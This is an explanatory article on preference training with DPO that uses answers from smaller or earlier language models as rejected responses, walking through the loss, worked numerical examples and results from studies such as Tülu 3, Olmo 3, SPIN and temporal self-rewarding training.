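# Using outputs from older or smaller models as negative examples in preference training

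## Preference pairs and how a model learns from them

Preference training comes late in a language model's development. Developers show the model two answers to the same request and adjust it so that the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the other. An easy way to get the worse answer is to ask a smaller model, or an earlier version of the same model, and assume that its answer will usually be worse. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair made this way. The request is a school arithmetic problem. Dani brings two and a half dozen cupcakes to a class of 27 students, one teacher and one aide, three students are out sick, and everyone present gets a cupcake. How many remain? Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, counts 26 people and correctly answers 4. The 1.5-billion-parameter version leaves out the two adults,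 subtracts 24 and answers 6. The 3B answer is labelled as preferred because it came from the larger model, so nobody had to check the arithmetic.

The request is called the prompt. The answer that training favours is called the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response, or negative. The model being trained is the student, and any model that writes answers for the dataset is a generator. In Geng and colleagues' main experiments, the student has 8 billion parameters and both generators are smaller.

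The labels "chosen" and "rejected" show only which of two responses was ranked higher. In another pair from the same dataset, the chosen response to a question about when humans first settled the world is longer and better organised than the rejected one, but it wrongly places the Levant in Europe.

### From imitation to comparison

The simplest way to teach a student model from written answers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to raise $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the log-probability that the student gives to that answer. The student learns to imitate the answers, so bad ones are of no use in SFT.

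A comparison can use the bad answer too. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that judgments of which answer is better are often easier to collect than expert answers. The standard way to use such judgments had been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two responses and mark the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score $r(x, y)$. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, which ties scores to choices:

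$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Raters pick each response half the time if the scores are equal, and pick the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time if it leads by 2 points. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximize its score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a constant, $\beta$, times the KL divergence between the two models, which measures how much their probability distributions differ.

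Human raters are slow, so many datasets rely on an LLM judge, a language model that developers prompt to score or rank responses. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge when they tested their own method. In one comparison of summaries, its verdicts matched human raters' 67 to 70% of the time, depending on the wording of the prompt, while two humans agreed with each other 65% of the time. Under the simpler prompt, however, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

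### The DPO loss

RLHF uses preference data to train a reward model, then uses that model to train the language model through reinforcement learning, which can be unstable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, it trains the language model directly on the preference data.

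The derivation is short. For any reward $r$, the language model that best trades reward against the drift penalty has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The term $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the student from the start of training, and $Z(x)$ scales the probabilities so that they sum to one. $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it runs over every possible answer. But solving for the reward gives

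$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and the last term depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share it, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts their rewards. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm yields the DPO loss, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

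The difference between the two logarithms in $\hat r_\theta$, called the log-ratio, measures how much more likely the student has become to write an answer since training began. It starts at zero for every answer, good or bad. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin, or how much more the chosen response has gained than the rejected one. The drift penalty is no longer a separate term because the reference model applies it implicitly, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

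The gradient shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The bracket on the right raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight in front of it starts at one half, falls towards zero as the student learns to favour the chosen response, and rises towards one if the student learns to favour the rejected one. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the student still gets wrong.

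Without the weight, training can fail. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler method that raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, without the weight. On summarisation, the resulting model produced meaningless text, including a summary that repeats the word "when" over and over.

The DPO loss doesn't measure how much better the chosen response is. It treats a pair with a tiny difference in quality the same as a pair with a huge one, and weights each pair only by the student's own probabilities. This matters when a dataset's labels come from model size. If the smaller model happens to write the better answer, DPO trains the student to prefer the worse one, without reducing the pair's weight to account for the wrong label. If other pairs teach the student to favor the better answer, the mislabeled pair gets even more weight.

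### One pair in numbers

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected response 0.1, the values that Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) use to plot the loss in *Rethinking DPO*. Suppose also that a training step moves the student to 0.5 and 0.05, which is a much larger change than a real step makes. The chosen log-ratio is then $\log(0.5/0.4) = 0.223$, the rejected log-ratio is $\log(0.05/0.1) = -0.693$, and the gap between them is 0.916. Multiplying this gap by $\beta$ gives the margin.

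| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step, any β | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| After the step, β = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.092 | 0.648 | 0.477 |
| After the step, β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.916 | 0.336 | 0.286 |

In the first row, the student already assigns the chosen response four times the probability of the rejected one, but the margin is still zero because DPO measures only the change since the start of training. A capable student may already assign a low probability to a small model's mistake, and training will still lower it.

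The other two rows show the effect of $\beta$. When $\beta$ is 1, the same movement reduces the pair's weight much more, so the pair stops having much effect sooner and the student ends up closer to the reference model. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues, the pair continues to affect training for much longer.

Real answers are hundreds of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so their probabilities are tiny and training code works with summed log-probabilities. These sums can change a lot during training. If the chosen response gains 10 units of log-probability and the rejected one loses 20, the margin at $\beta = 0.1$ is 3, the loss is 0.049 and the weight is 0.047, less than a tenth of its initial value.

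Values of $\beta$ do not carry over easily from one paper to another. Geng and colleagues try a $\beta$ of 5 or 10, far above the usual default of 0.1, but they divide each log-ratio by the length of the answer. Their chosen responses from the 3B model average 709 tokens, so a $\beta$ of 5 is equivalent to about 0.007 without that division, which keeps the model less close to the reference model than the default does.

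The margin in the formula depends only on a difference, so the loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as Cho and colleagues stress.

### Where the rejected response comes from

The loss accepts any two responses, regardless of their source. On-policy responses are sampled from the current student, and off-policy responses come from any other model or version. Rafailov and colleagues originally sampled both responses from the reference model. The student starts as a copy of that model, so the data is on-policy at first and gradually becomes off-policy as the student changes.

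Developers who reuse a public dataset start with off-policy data. Rafailov and colleagues recommend that they first run SFT on the chosen responses, so that the reference model at least resembles the source of the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that off-policy data hurts DPO more than it hurts reinforcement learning, but also that too much on-policy data makes training unstable.

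A developer can get a rejected response in at least five ways:

- People rank two answers and the loser becomes the negative. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, with 170,000 dialogues, works like this.
- The student writes several answers and some scorer picks the worse ones. For a test on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues drew four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and let a sentiment classifier sort them into six pairs per opening.
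- Someone spoils an answer on purpose. Geng and colleagues suggest targeted corruptions of existing data, and in one controlled test they instructed a generator to write exactly two bold sections for the rejected response and three for the chosen one.
- A smaller model answers the same prompt, as in the cupcake pair.
- An older version answers it. This may be an earlier checkpoint (a saved state) of the student or a model from a previous generation. One dataset that Geng and colleagues used to train Llama 3 students includes answers from Llama 2 chat models, although there GPT-4's scores, and not the age of the model, decided which answer lost.

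Human rankers and LLM judges have to read both answers in a pair. Labeling answers by the size or age of the model that wrote them saves that work. It also makes the rejected responses off-policy, and usually the chosen ones too, except when the student model writes the chosen responses and a smaller model supplies only the negatives.

The original DPO experiments hint that a model can learn something from the rejected response itself. On summarisation, SFT on the chosen responses alone did not improve the model significantly, while after DPO on the full pairs, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the human-written references about 61% of the time. However, the negatives in those pairs were picked by people who had read both summaries. Pan and colleagues doubt that the negative matters much, because they varied the quality of the rejected responses while holding the chosen ones fixed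 and saw little change in the result. Geng and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the gap between the two answers matters more than how good either one is.

And if it helps, what exactly does it teach? Pan and colleagues prove a result that makes the question sharper. Suppose that the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then

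$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

When one 3B model writes every chosen response and one 1.5B model writes every rejected one, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are those two models. The formula has no term for quality, so training raises the probability of whatever the larger model writes more often than the smaller one and lowers the probability of whatever it writes less often, whether or not that makes the responses better.

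The cupcake pair has several such differences. The rejected response gets the count wrong, but it also opens with a numbered four-step plan, which the chosen response lacks. If two generators differed only in this habit, with the smaller one opening half of its answers with a plan and the larger one a fifth, the formula at $\beta = 0.1$ would cut the student's odds of writing a plan by a factor of about a million. Actual training stops far short of that optimum (Geng and colleagues make a single pass over the data), but it still pushes the student away from writing numbered plans as well as from forgetting to count the teacher and aide.

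## Pairing a larger model's answers with a smaller model's

Building a dataset of pairs like the cupcake one takes three steps, and often a fourth:

1. Collect prompts, usually from an existing training set that covers maths, code, conversation and other uses.
2. Have a larger model and a smaller model answer every prompt.
3. Label the larger model's answer as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected, without reading either. This rule is the size heuristic.
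4. Filter out pairs that are likely to do harm, such as those with a broken chosen answer or a prompt that also appears in a benchmark (a standard test set).

The size heuristic takes no extra work to apply, but it mislabels every pair in which the smaller model answers better. The share of mislabeled pairs depends on the two models, and developers differ in how much they do to reduce it.

### The first datasets

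Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, wanted to train an assistant without human raters and without copying a commercial model such as ChatGPT. They generated answers with LLaMA models, which Meta had released without any training as assistants, so they put a few sample conversations before each question to show the model how an assistant replies. Earlier research had found that people somewhat prefer answers from larger models and from models shown more sample conversations. Kim and colleagues turned these findings into a rule for ranking answers, and added the assumption that better sample conversations lead to better answers.

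Five generators answered each of 10,000 prompts. To check the ranking, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each generator with Alpaca 7B, an early open assistant, on 80 questions. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order.

| Assumed rank | Model | Sample conversations | Wins out of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLaMA 30B | 3, newly written | 77 |
| 2 | LLaMA 30B | 5, standard | 39 |
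| 3 | LLaMA 13B | 3, standard | 17 |
| 4 | LLaMA 7B | 3, standard | 12 |
| 5 | LLaMA 7B | 1, standard | 12 |

The assumed order holds, but the sample conversations matter more than size. Kim and colleagues also tested a 7B model with the newly written conversations, and it won 52 comparisons, more than the 30B model won with the standard conversations. Pairing answers from those two and labeling the larger model's as better would probably produce more wrong labels than right ones. The three lowest-ranked generators hardly differ, so labels on pairs of their answers may be little better than guesses.

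Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking is often wrong for individual answers and that these errors made training unstable, so they added two filters. The first discards answers with phrases such as "I don't know". It also removes pairs whose chosen answer is suspiciously short, by requiring that answer to be longer than either the rejected one or the average answer to that prompt minus half a standard deviation. The second keeps a pair only if a separate reward model, which they trained on 20,000 pairs of answers from the question site Stack Exchange, scores the chosen answer higher. Five ranked answers give ten possible pairs per prompt, so 10,000 prompts could have yielded 100,000 pairs, but the final dataset has about 13,000.

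The filters made a large difference. Kim and colleagues trained a new reward model on the pairs and measured how often it matched human preferences in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. With both filters, it matched them 65.2% of the time. Without the filter on phrases and length, the rate fell to 55.5%, below the 59.4% from always picking the longer answer. They then used the reward model to select answers for SFT and to score the student during reinforcement learning. Human raters preferred the resulting 7B assistant, ALMoST, to Alpaca 55% of the time.

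In *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023) paired answers from three OpenAI models, GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older InstructGPT, and trained on the pairs directly with DPO, without filtering them. In every pair, they preferred the answer from the model that ranked higher on AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard on which GPT-4 judges pairs of answers. Cost was a large part of the motive, since they estimated that having GPT-4 label 5 million examples would cost $150,000.

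The student was a 7B LLaMA model, and the prompts were the 52,000 in Alpaca's training set. The last two columns of the table show how often GPT-4 preferred the DPO student to a copy of LLaMA trained only to imitate ChatGPT or GPT-4.

| Pair | Stronger model's win rate on the leaderboard | Student's win rate against ChatGPT imitator | Student's win rate against GPT-4 imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 over InstructGPT | 95.3% | 59.6% | 45.2% |
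| GPT-4 over ChatGPT | 83.5% | 56.0% | 41.6% |
| ChatGPT over InstructGPT | 89.4% | 48.6% | 32.8% |

Pairing GPT-4 with InstructGPT, the two models furthest apart, gave the best student. Xu and colleagues suggest that this pair had the fewest wrong labels, but that can't be the whole explanation. By the leaderboard figures, about 11% of the labels are wrong for ChatGPT over InstructGPT and about 17% for GPT-4 over ChatGPT, yet the student trained on the ChatGPT-over-InstructGPT pairs did worse. The quality of the chosen answers probably mattered too, since GPT-4 wrote better ones than ChatGPT.

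None of these students beat the GPT-4 imitator. DPO helped only when the student had gone through SFT first. Xu and colleagues gave a student that had already imitated ChatGPT one pass of DPO, with GPT-4's answers preferred over InstructGPT's. It then beat the GPT-4 imitator 58.7% of the time, while one pass of SFT on GPT-4's answers reached only 53.2%. Three passes of SFT reached 62.1%, and adding a pass of DPO after those raised the figure to 66.5%. GPT-4 judged every comparison, and Xu and colleagues note that it may slightly favour models that imitate it.

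The order of the pairs made a small difference. The win rate was 59.8% when training began with pairs that preferred GPT-4's answers to InstructGPT's and gradually replaced GPT-4's answers with ChatGPT's, compared with 56.8% in the reverse order. DPO also helped Orca, a stronger 13B student model already trained on GPT-4's answers. More SFT on such answers brought no significant gain on AlpacaEval, but the DPO version beat the SFT version in 55.8% of comparisons.

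Reinforcement learning on the same pairs failed badly. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on them and then trained the student to maximise its score, and the student learned to write gibberish. When asked for a vegan version of a fried rice recipe, it wrote a string of broken words that scored 34.6, while a sensible answer from the SFT model scored 22.2. Xu and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to rely on superficial differences in wording between GPT-4 and InstructGPT. Kim and colleagues' reward model did not fail in this way, perhaps because of the filters, although the two projects differed in many other respects.

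### Removing the strong models

GPT-4 and ChatGPT were much stronger than a 7B LLaMA model, so the chosen answers in Xu and colleagues' data were worth imitating on their own. Geng and colleagues asked whether the method still works without answers from much stronger models. They started from the recipe for Tülu 3, a 2024 family of open models with published training methods, and removed every generator and judge with more than 3 billion parameters.

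| | Tülu 3 recipe | Geng and colleagues' recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 271,000 | The same |
| Student | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | The same |
| Generators | Many models, some with 70 billion parameters or more | Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B |
| Chosen response | The answer that GPT-4o scores highest | The 3B model's answer |
| Rejected response | A lower-scoring answer | The 1.5B model's answer |
| Cost of labelling | About 10,000 dollars | Nothing |
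| Computation for generating answers | 100% | About 6% |
| Average quality of chosen responses, as GPT-4o scores them | 4.44 out of 5 | 3.98 out of 5 |

The new recipe saves less than four cents per prompt on labels, close to Xu and colleagues' estimate of three cents per example. The total saving is modest for 271,000 prompts but considerable for several million. The recipe also doesn't need a model stronger than the student, so it can be used for tasks where no such model exists. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's average score on 11 benchmarks.

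The recipe pairs each model with the next size down in its family. Geng and colleagues built two more datasets this way, one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B and another from Llama 3.2 3B and 1B. Models in one family usually share much of their training, so their answers should differ less in style than those of GPT-4 and InstructGPT. Some differences remain, such as the numbered plan in the cupcake pair.

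### One wrong label in five

To measure the errors, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models. Its labels matched the size heuristic's 80.5% of the time. A batch of 100 pairs would therefore have 19 or 20 wrong labels on average, each pushing the student away from the answer that GPT-4o prefers. About two batches in three would have between 16 and 23 wrong labels, and practically none would have more wrong labels than right ones. Over 271,000 prompts, the wrong labels would add up to about 53,000.

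The DPO weight determines what these errors do to training. Suppose that GPT-4o is always right and that all 100 pairs are equally difficult, so that the student favours the better answer by the same margin $m$ in each of them. A correctly labelled pair then has the weight $\sigma(-m)$, and a mislabelled pair has the weight $\sigma(m)$. Adding up the weights gives the pull in each direction:

| Margin in favour of the better answer | Pull from the 80.5 correct labels | Pull from the 19.5 wrong labels | Net pull towards the better answer |
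|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | 9.8 | 30.5 |
| 0.5 | 30.4 | 12.1 | 18.3 |
| 1 | 21.6 | 14.3 | 7.4 |
| 1.42 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 0 |

With perfect labels, the pull at the start would be 50, so the errors remove 39% of it. They also limit how far the student can go, because the correct pairs lose weight and the wrong ones gain it until the two sides balance at

$$m = \log\frac{0.805}{0.195} \approx 1.42$$

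Without errors, the margin would keep growing as long as training continued. Random errors therefore make the student learn more slowly and stop earlier, but it still moves in the right direction.

The errors may not be random, however. The size heuristic always labels the larger model's answer as better, which is wrong in one pair out of five. If the larger model has some recognisable habit, a student that favours the habit fits all 100 labels, while one that favours quality fits only about 80.

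The size heuristic can also agree with GPT-4o and still be wrong. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only about 65% of the time. If GPT-4o were wrong on one pair in ten, and its mistakes were unrelated to model size, the heuristic would be right about 88% of the time. But the heuristic and GPT-4o could make the same mistakes, because LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, as Rafailov and colleagues saw with summaries, and larger models often write longer ones.

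Correcting the labels made little difference to the average score. Geng and colleagues trained a second student on the same answers with GPT-4o's labels, and it averaged 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the student trained with the size labels. GPT-4o's labels did help on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, raising the score from 57.7 to 62.4.

### Size labels for a reasoning model

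Developers soon used the method in models they released. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) cites SmolLM3, a small open reasoning model (Bakouch and colleagues, 2025), as an earlier example of pairing answers from models of unequal reasoning ability. The Allen Institute for AI took the same approach with Olmo 3, its family of open 7B and 32B models.

The Olmo 3 Think models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The institute's earlier recipe had an LLM judge rank answers from a varied pool of models, but few models had openly available reasoning. So Ettinger and colleagues used only two, taking the chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model is more than 50 times the size of the smaller one, compared with twice the size in Geng and colleagues' main dataset.

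The dataset has 200,000 prompts covering conversation, maths, code, science and safety. Ettinger and colleagues removed prompts that overlapped with their benchmarks. They filtered the chosen responses for unwanted topics and for text that reveals which model wrote them. They did not filter the rejected responses, reasoning that mistakes in them may make the contrast more useful.

They then compared two ways of training a 7B student: further SFT on the 32B model's answers, and DPO on the full pairs. The table gives averages over ten benchmarks and lists three of them separately.

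| | Average | AIME 2025 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, chosen | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, rejected | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Student before either | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Student after SFT on chosen | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| Student after DPO on pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Further SFT on the 32B model's answers lowered the student's score on all ten benchmarks, even though the 32B model outscores the student on every one. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the student had already learned from better data, so that imitating these answers no longer helped. DPO with the same answers as the chosen responses raised the student's average score by 2.6 points. The gains were largest in maths and code, but instruction following fell by 4.5 points.

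Unlike in Geng and colleagues' main result, the chosen responses here come from a model much stronger than the student. The comparison changes both the training method and the data, so it can't show how much the 0.6B answers contributed. Measuring that would require keeping DPO and the chosen responses fixed and replacing only the negatives.

The benefit of DPO lasted through the next stage of training, in which reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program or an LLM judge scores highly. After that stage, the student averaged 74.1 with DPO and 71.9 without it, although each figure comes from a single run.

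Ettinger and colleagues made only one pass over the data in the DPO stage and tried several dataset sizes, because too much preference training makes the model worse. They trained the final 7B model on 150,000 pairs.

### Adding judged pairs

Olmo 3 Instruct, another branch of the family, answers without writing out its reasoning. Many more models can generate answers of this kind, so an LLM judge was an option again. Ettinger and colleagues built a dataset of about 260,000 prompts from several types of pair:

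- Size-labelled pairs again come from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, with the reasoning switched off.
- For judge-labelled pairs, several models answer the same prompt and GPT-4.1 scores the answers.
- Another 10,000 pairs are conversations with several turns. An LLM extends an existing prompt, either by writing follow-up requests or by adding related questions before it. The two versions differ only in the last reply, which comes from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 in some conversations and from the two Qwen3 models in others. The stronger model's reply is the chosen one.

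Ettinger and colleagues first made the judge-labelled pairs by replacing the judge and the generators in their older recipe with newer models, but the new data did no better than the data for the previous generation, OLMo 2. They suspected that the newer generators were so good that even the rejected responses were strong, which left little contrast within the pairs. They then included answers from weaker models in every set that GPT-4.1 scored, and always used the lowest-scoring answer as the negative.

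The next table compares the sources of data on a 7B student. The averages cover nine benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, SFT only | 51.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 83.2 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 84.5 |
| Judged pairs, newer models | 55.4 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 80.8 |
| Judged pairs, with weak models added | 56.3 | 50.4 | 71.6 | 81.9 |
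| Judged pairs, with weak models and the worst answer as negative | 57.4 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 82.3 |
| Size-labelled pairs only | 57.6 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 |
| Size-labelled and judged pairs | 60.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 |

Making the negatives worse added two points to the average. This is better evidence for the value of weak negatives than the experiment with Olmo 3 Think, because the training method stays the same. The test is still imperfect, because adding weak models to the pool can occasionally change the chosen answer as well as the rejected one.

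Training on size-labelled pairs alone worked as well as training on the best judged data, and it needed no judge. The two kinds of data helped with different things, however. Size-labelled pairs improved maths much more but lowered the instruction-following score by 4.6 points. Combining the two kept the maths gain and recovered nearly all of the lost points. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of data complement each other. But about 70% of the combination's advantage over size labels alone comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. On the other eight, the average advantage is about one point.

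The choice of prompts had less predictable effects. Adding more code prompts, for example, made the student worse at code. The best amount of data also varied by task. Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 size-labelled pairs. When those scores began to fall, scores on the AIME 2024 maths problems were still rising. Ettinger and colleagues chose a mix by comparing nine candidates with a roughly uniform sample of the prompts.

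### Controlling length

In Olmo 3's data, the chosen responses tend to be longer than the rejected ones, whether the pairs are labelled by model size or by a judge. The chosen response is at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the size-labelled pairs, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs. A student model trained on such data learns to write long responses whether or not the extra text is useful.

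For ordinary conversation and the multi-turn pairs, Ettinger and colleagues kept only pairs whose two responses differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. Kim and colleagues' earlier length rule instead guarded against very short answers, because those from an early LLaMA model were often failures.

The length limit made Olmo 3 Instruct's answers much shorter and lowered its scores on maths benchmarks, where longer answers help. The developers accepted the lower scores because they preferred the shorter answers almost every time they tried the models themselves. After reinforcement learning, the model with the limit performed better than the one without it. Ettinger and colleagues think this is because the 7B model could write at most about 8,000 tokens per answer at that stage, and a concise model uses that space better.

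## Using earlier versions of a model as the source of rejected answers

Labelling by age works like labelling by size, but it requires only an earlier version of the model, which most developers already have. The older version can be any of these:

- **The previous training round.** The student trains in several rounds, and each round takes its negatives from the model that the last round produced.
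- **A frozen early checkpoint.** This could be the student as it was after SFT, or before it learned from a stronger model's answers (distillation). It stays the same while the student improves.
- **An older generation.** A developer might use Llama 2 to write negatives for a Llama 3 student.

When rejected answers come from the previous round's model, they improve along with the student, so the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers tends to close during training, whereas the quality of rejected answers from a fixed model stays the same.

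### The previous training round

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, designed self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) for developers who have an SFT dataset but no rankings and no judge. It works as follows:

1. Start with a model that has already gone through SFT on the dataset.
2. Have the model answer the dataset's prompts again.
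3. Pair each answer in the dataset, as the chosen response, with the model's new answer, as the rejected one.
4. Train the model on these pairs, using a copy of it from before this round as the reference model.
5. Return to step 2 with the trained model.

One prompt is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer is that they probably take buses, with a caveat that no current data is available. The SFT model instead makes up statistics, with 55% of commuters driving and 12% cycling. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer also includes the caveat and gives no percentages.

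The loss is the same as in DPO, except that the previous round's model, $\pi_t$, is both the reference model and the source of the negatives. At the start of a round, the student is identical to $\pi_t$. Every pair then has a weight of one half, and the average gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{data}}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big]\Big)$$

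The second average, over the model's own samples, is zero. Probabilities must sum to one, so a model can't make everything it writes more likely, and the gradients from its own samples cancel out on average. The first step of each round is therefore, on average, an SFT step on the dataset's answers. The negatives begin to affect the average update once the student has moved away from $\pi_t$, and they then push it further from $\pi_t$'s answers.

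If $\pi_t$ already writes exactly like the dataset, the first average is zero as well, and the student has nothing left to learn. Chen and colleagues prove that training stops at this point and, for a suitable $\beta$, only there. They also derive where a full round of training would end:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

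This is Pan and colleagues' formula with $\pi_t$ as both the rejected distribution and the reference model. Suppose that the model invents statistics in 40% of its answers, that the dataset does so in 10%, and that they differ in no other way. The formula then gives these rates:

| β | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 10% |
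| 0.5 | 40% | 2% | 40% |

When $\beta$ is 1, the model reproduces the dataset after a single round. When it is 0.5, the model overshoots, and the next round trains it to invent statistics again. Real training stops well short of these endpoints, but Chen and colleagues recommend a larger $\beta$ as the model gets closer to the data.

The main SPIN experiment started with a 7B model already trained on UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations, and reused 50,000 prompts from that set. The model's average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 in four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two together about 1. By comparison, two more passes of SFT on the full dataset added less than one point.

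Training longer in the first round did not reach the second round's score. The second round's new rejected answers may explain this, but that round also had twice as many pairs, because Chen and colleagues added new pairs to those from the first round.

SPIN is meant for human answers, but OpenAI's models wrote the conversations in UltraChat, so the student was still learning from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of chosen answers limits what SPIN can achieve.

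### A frozen early checkpoint

Self-rewarding training removes that ceiling by having the student write the chosen responses too. The student answers each prompt several times and scores its own answers as an LLM judge. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring becomes the negative. The student is then trained on these pairs with DPO, and the process repeats.

The trouble is that the worst answers improve along with the best. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs. The gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank to about a ninth of its initial size. The student's internal representations of the two responses, $h_w$ and $h_l$, also became more similar, which weakens the training signal:

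$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \le C\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

The left side is the size of the bracket in the DPO gradient, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the pair. The proof assumes that the gradient changes smoothly with the representation. If the student represents two answers in nearly the same way, the updates that raise one and lower the other almost cancel out. The DPO weight can't compensate for this because it never exceeds 1.

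Their remedy is to take negatives from the initial SFT model and to look for better chosen responses:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all of them.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen response. The initial model's worst answer becomes the negative if it scores below the current model's worst. Otherwise, the current model's worst answer is the negative.
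3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the best of them scores higher than the chosen response, it takes its place.
4. The current model then trains on the updated pairs, and the next round begins.

Answers here are therefore never labeled only by the age of the model that wrote them. The next table gives the best results for Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4o compared the student's answers with those of a GPT-4 model. The scores in the last column are corrected for GPT-4o's preference for long answers.

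| Method | Rounds | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial SFT model | – | 5.96% | 8.73% |
| SPIN | 4 | 6.83% | 8.93% |
| Self-rewarding | 4 | 19.69% | 19.92% |
| Self-rewarding with early negatives | 4 | 29.06% | 25.73% |
| Full method | 2 | 29.44% | 27.94% |

Each round of the full method trains two models, so two rounds take about as much compute as four rounds of the other methods. When compute is matched this way, the early negatives account for nearly all of the gain in raw win rate and about three quarters of the length-controlled gain. SPIN barely improved the student, which suggests that Chen and colleagues' results depend on the model, the data or the benchmarks.

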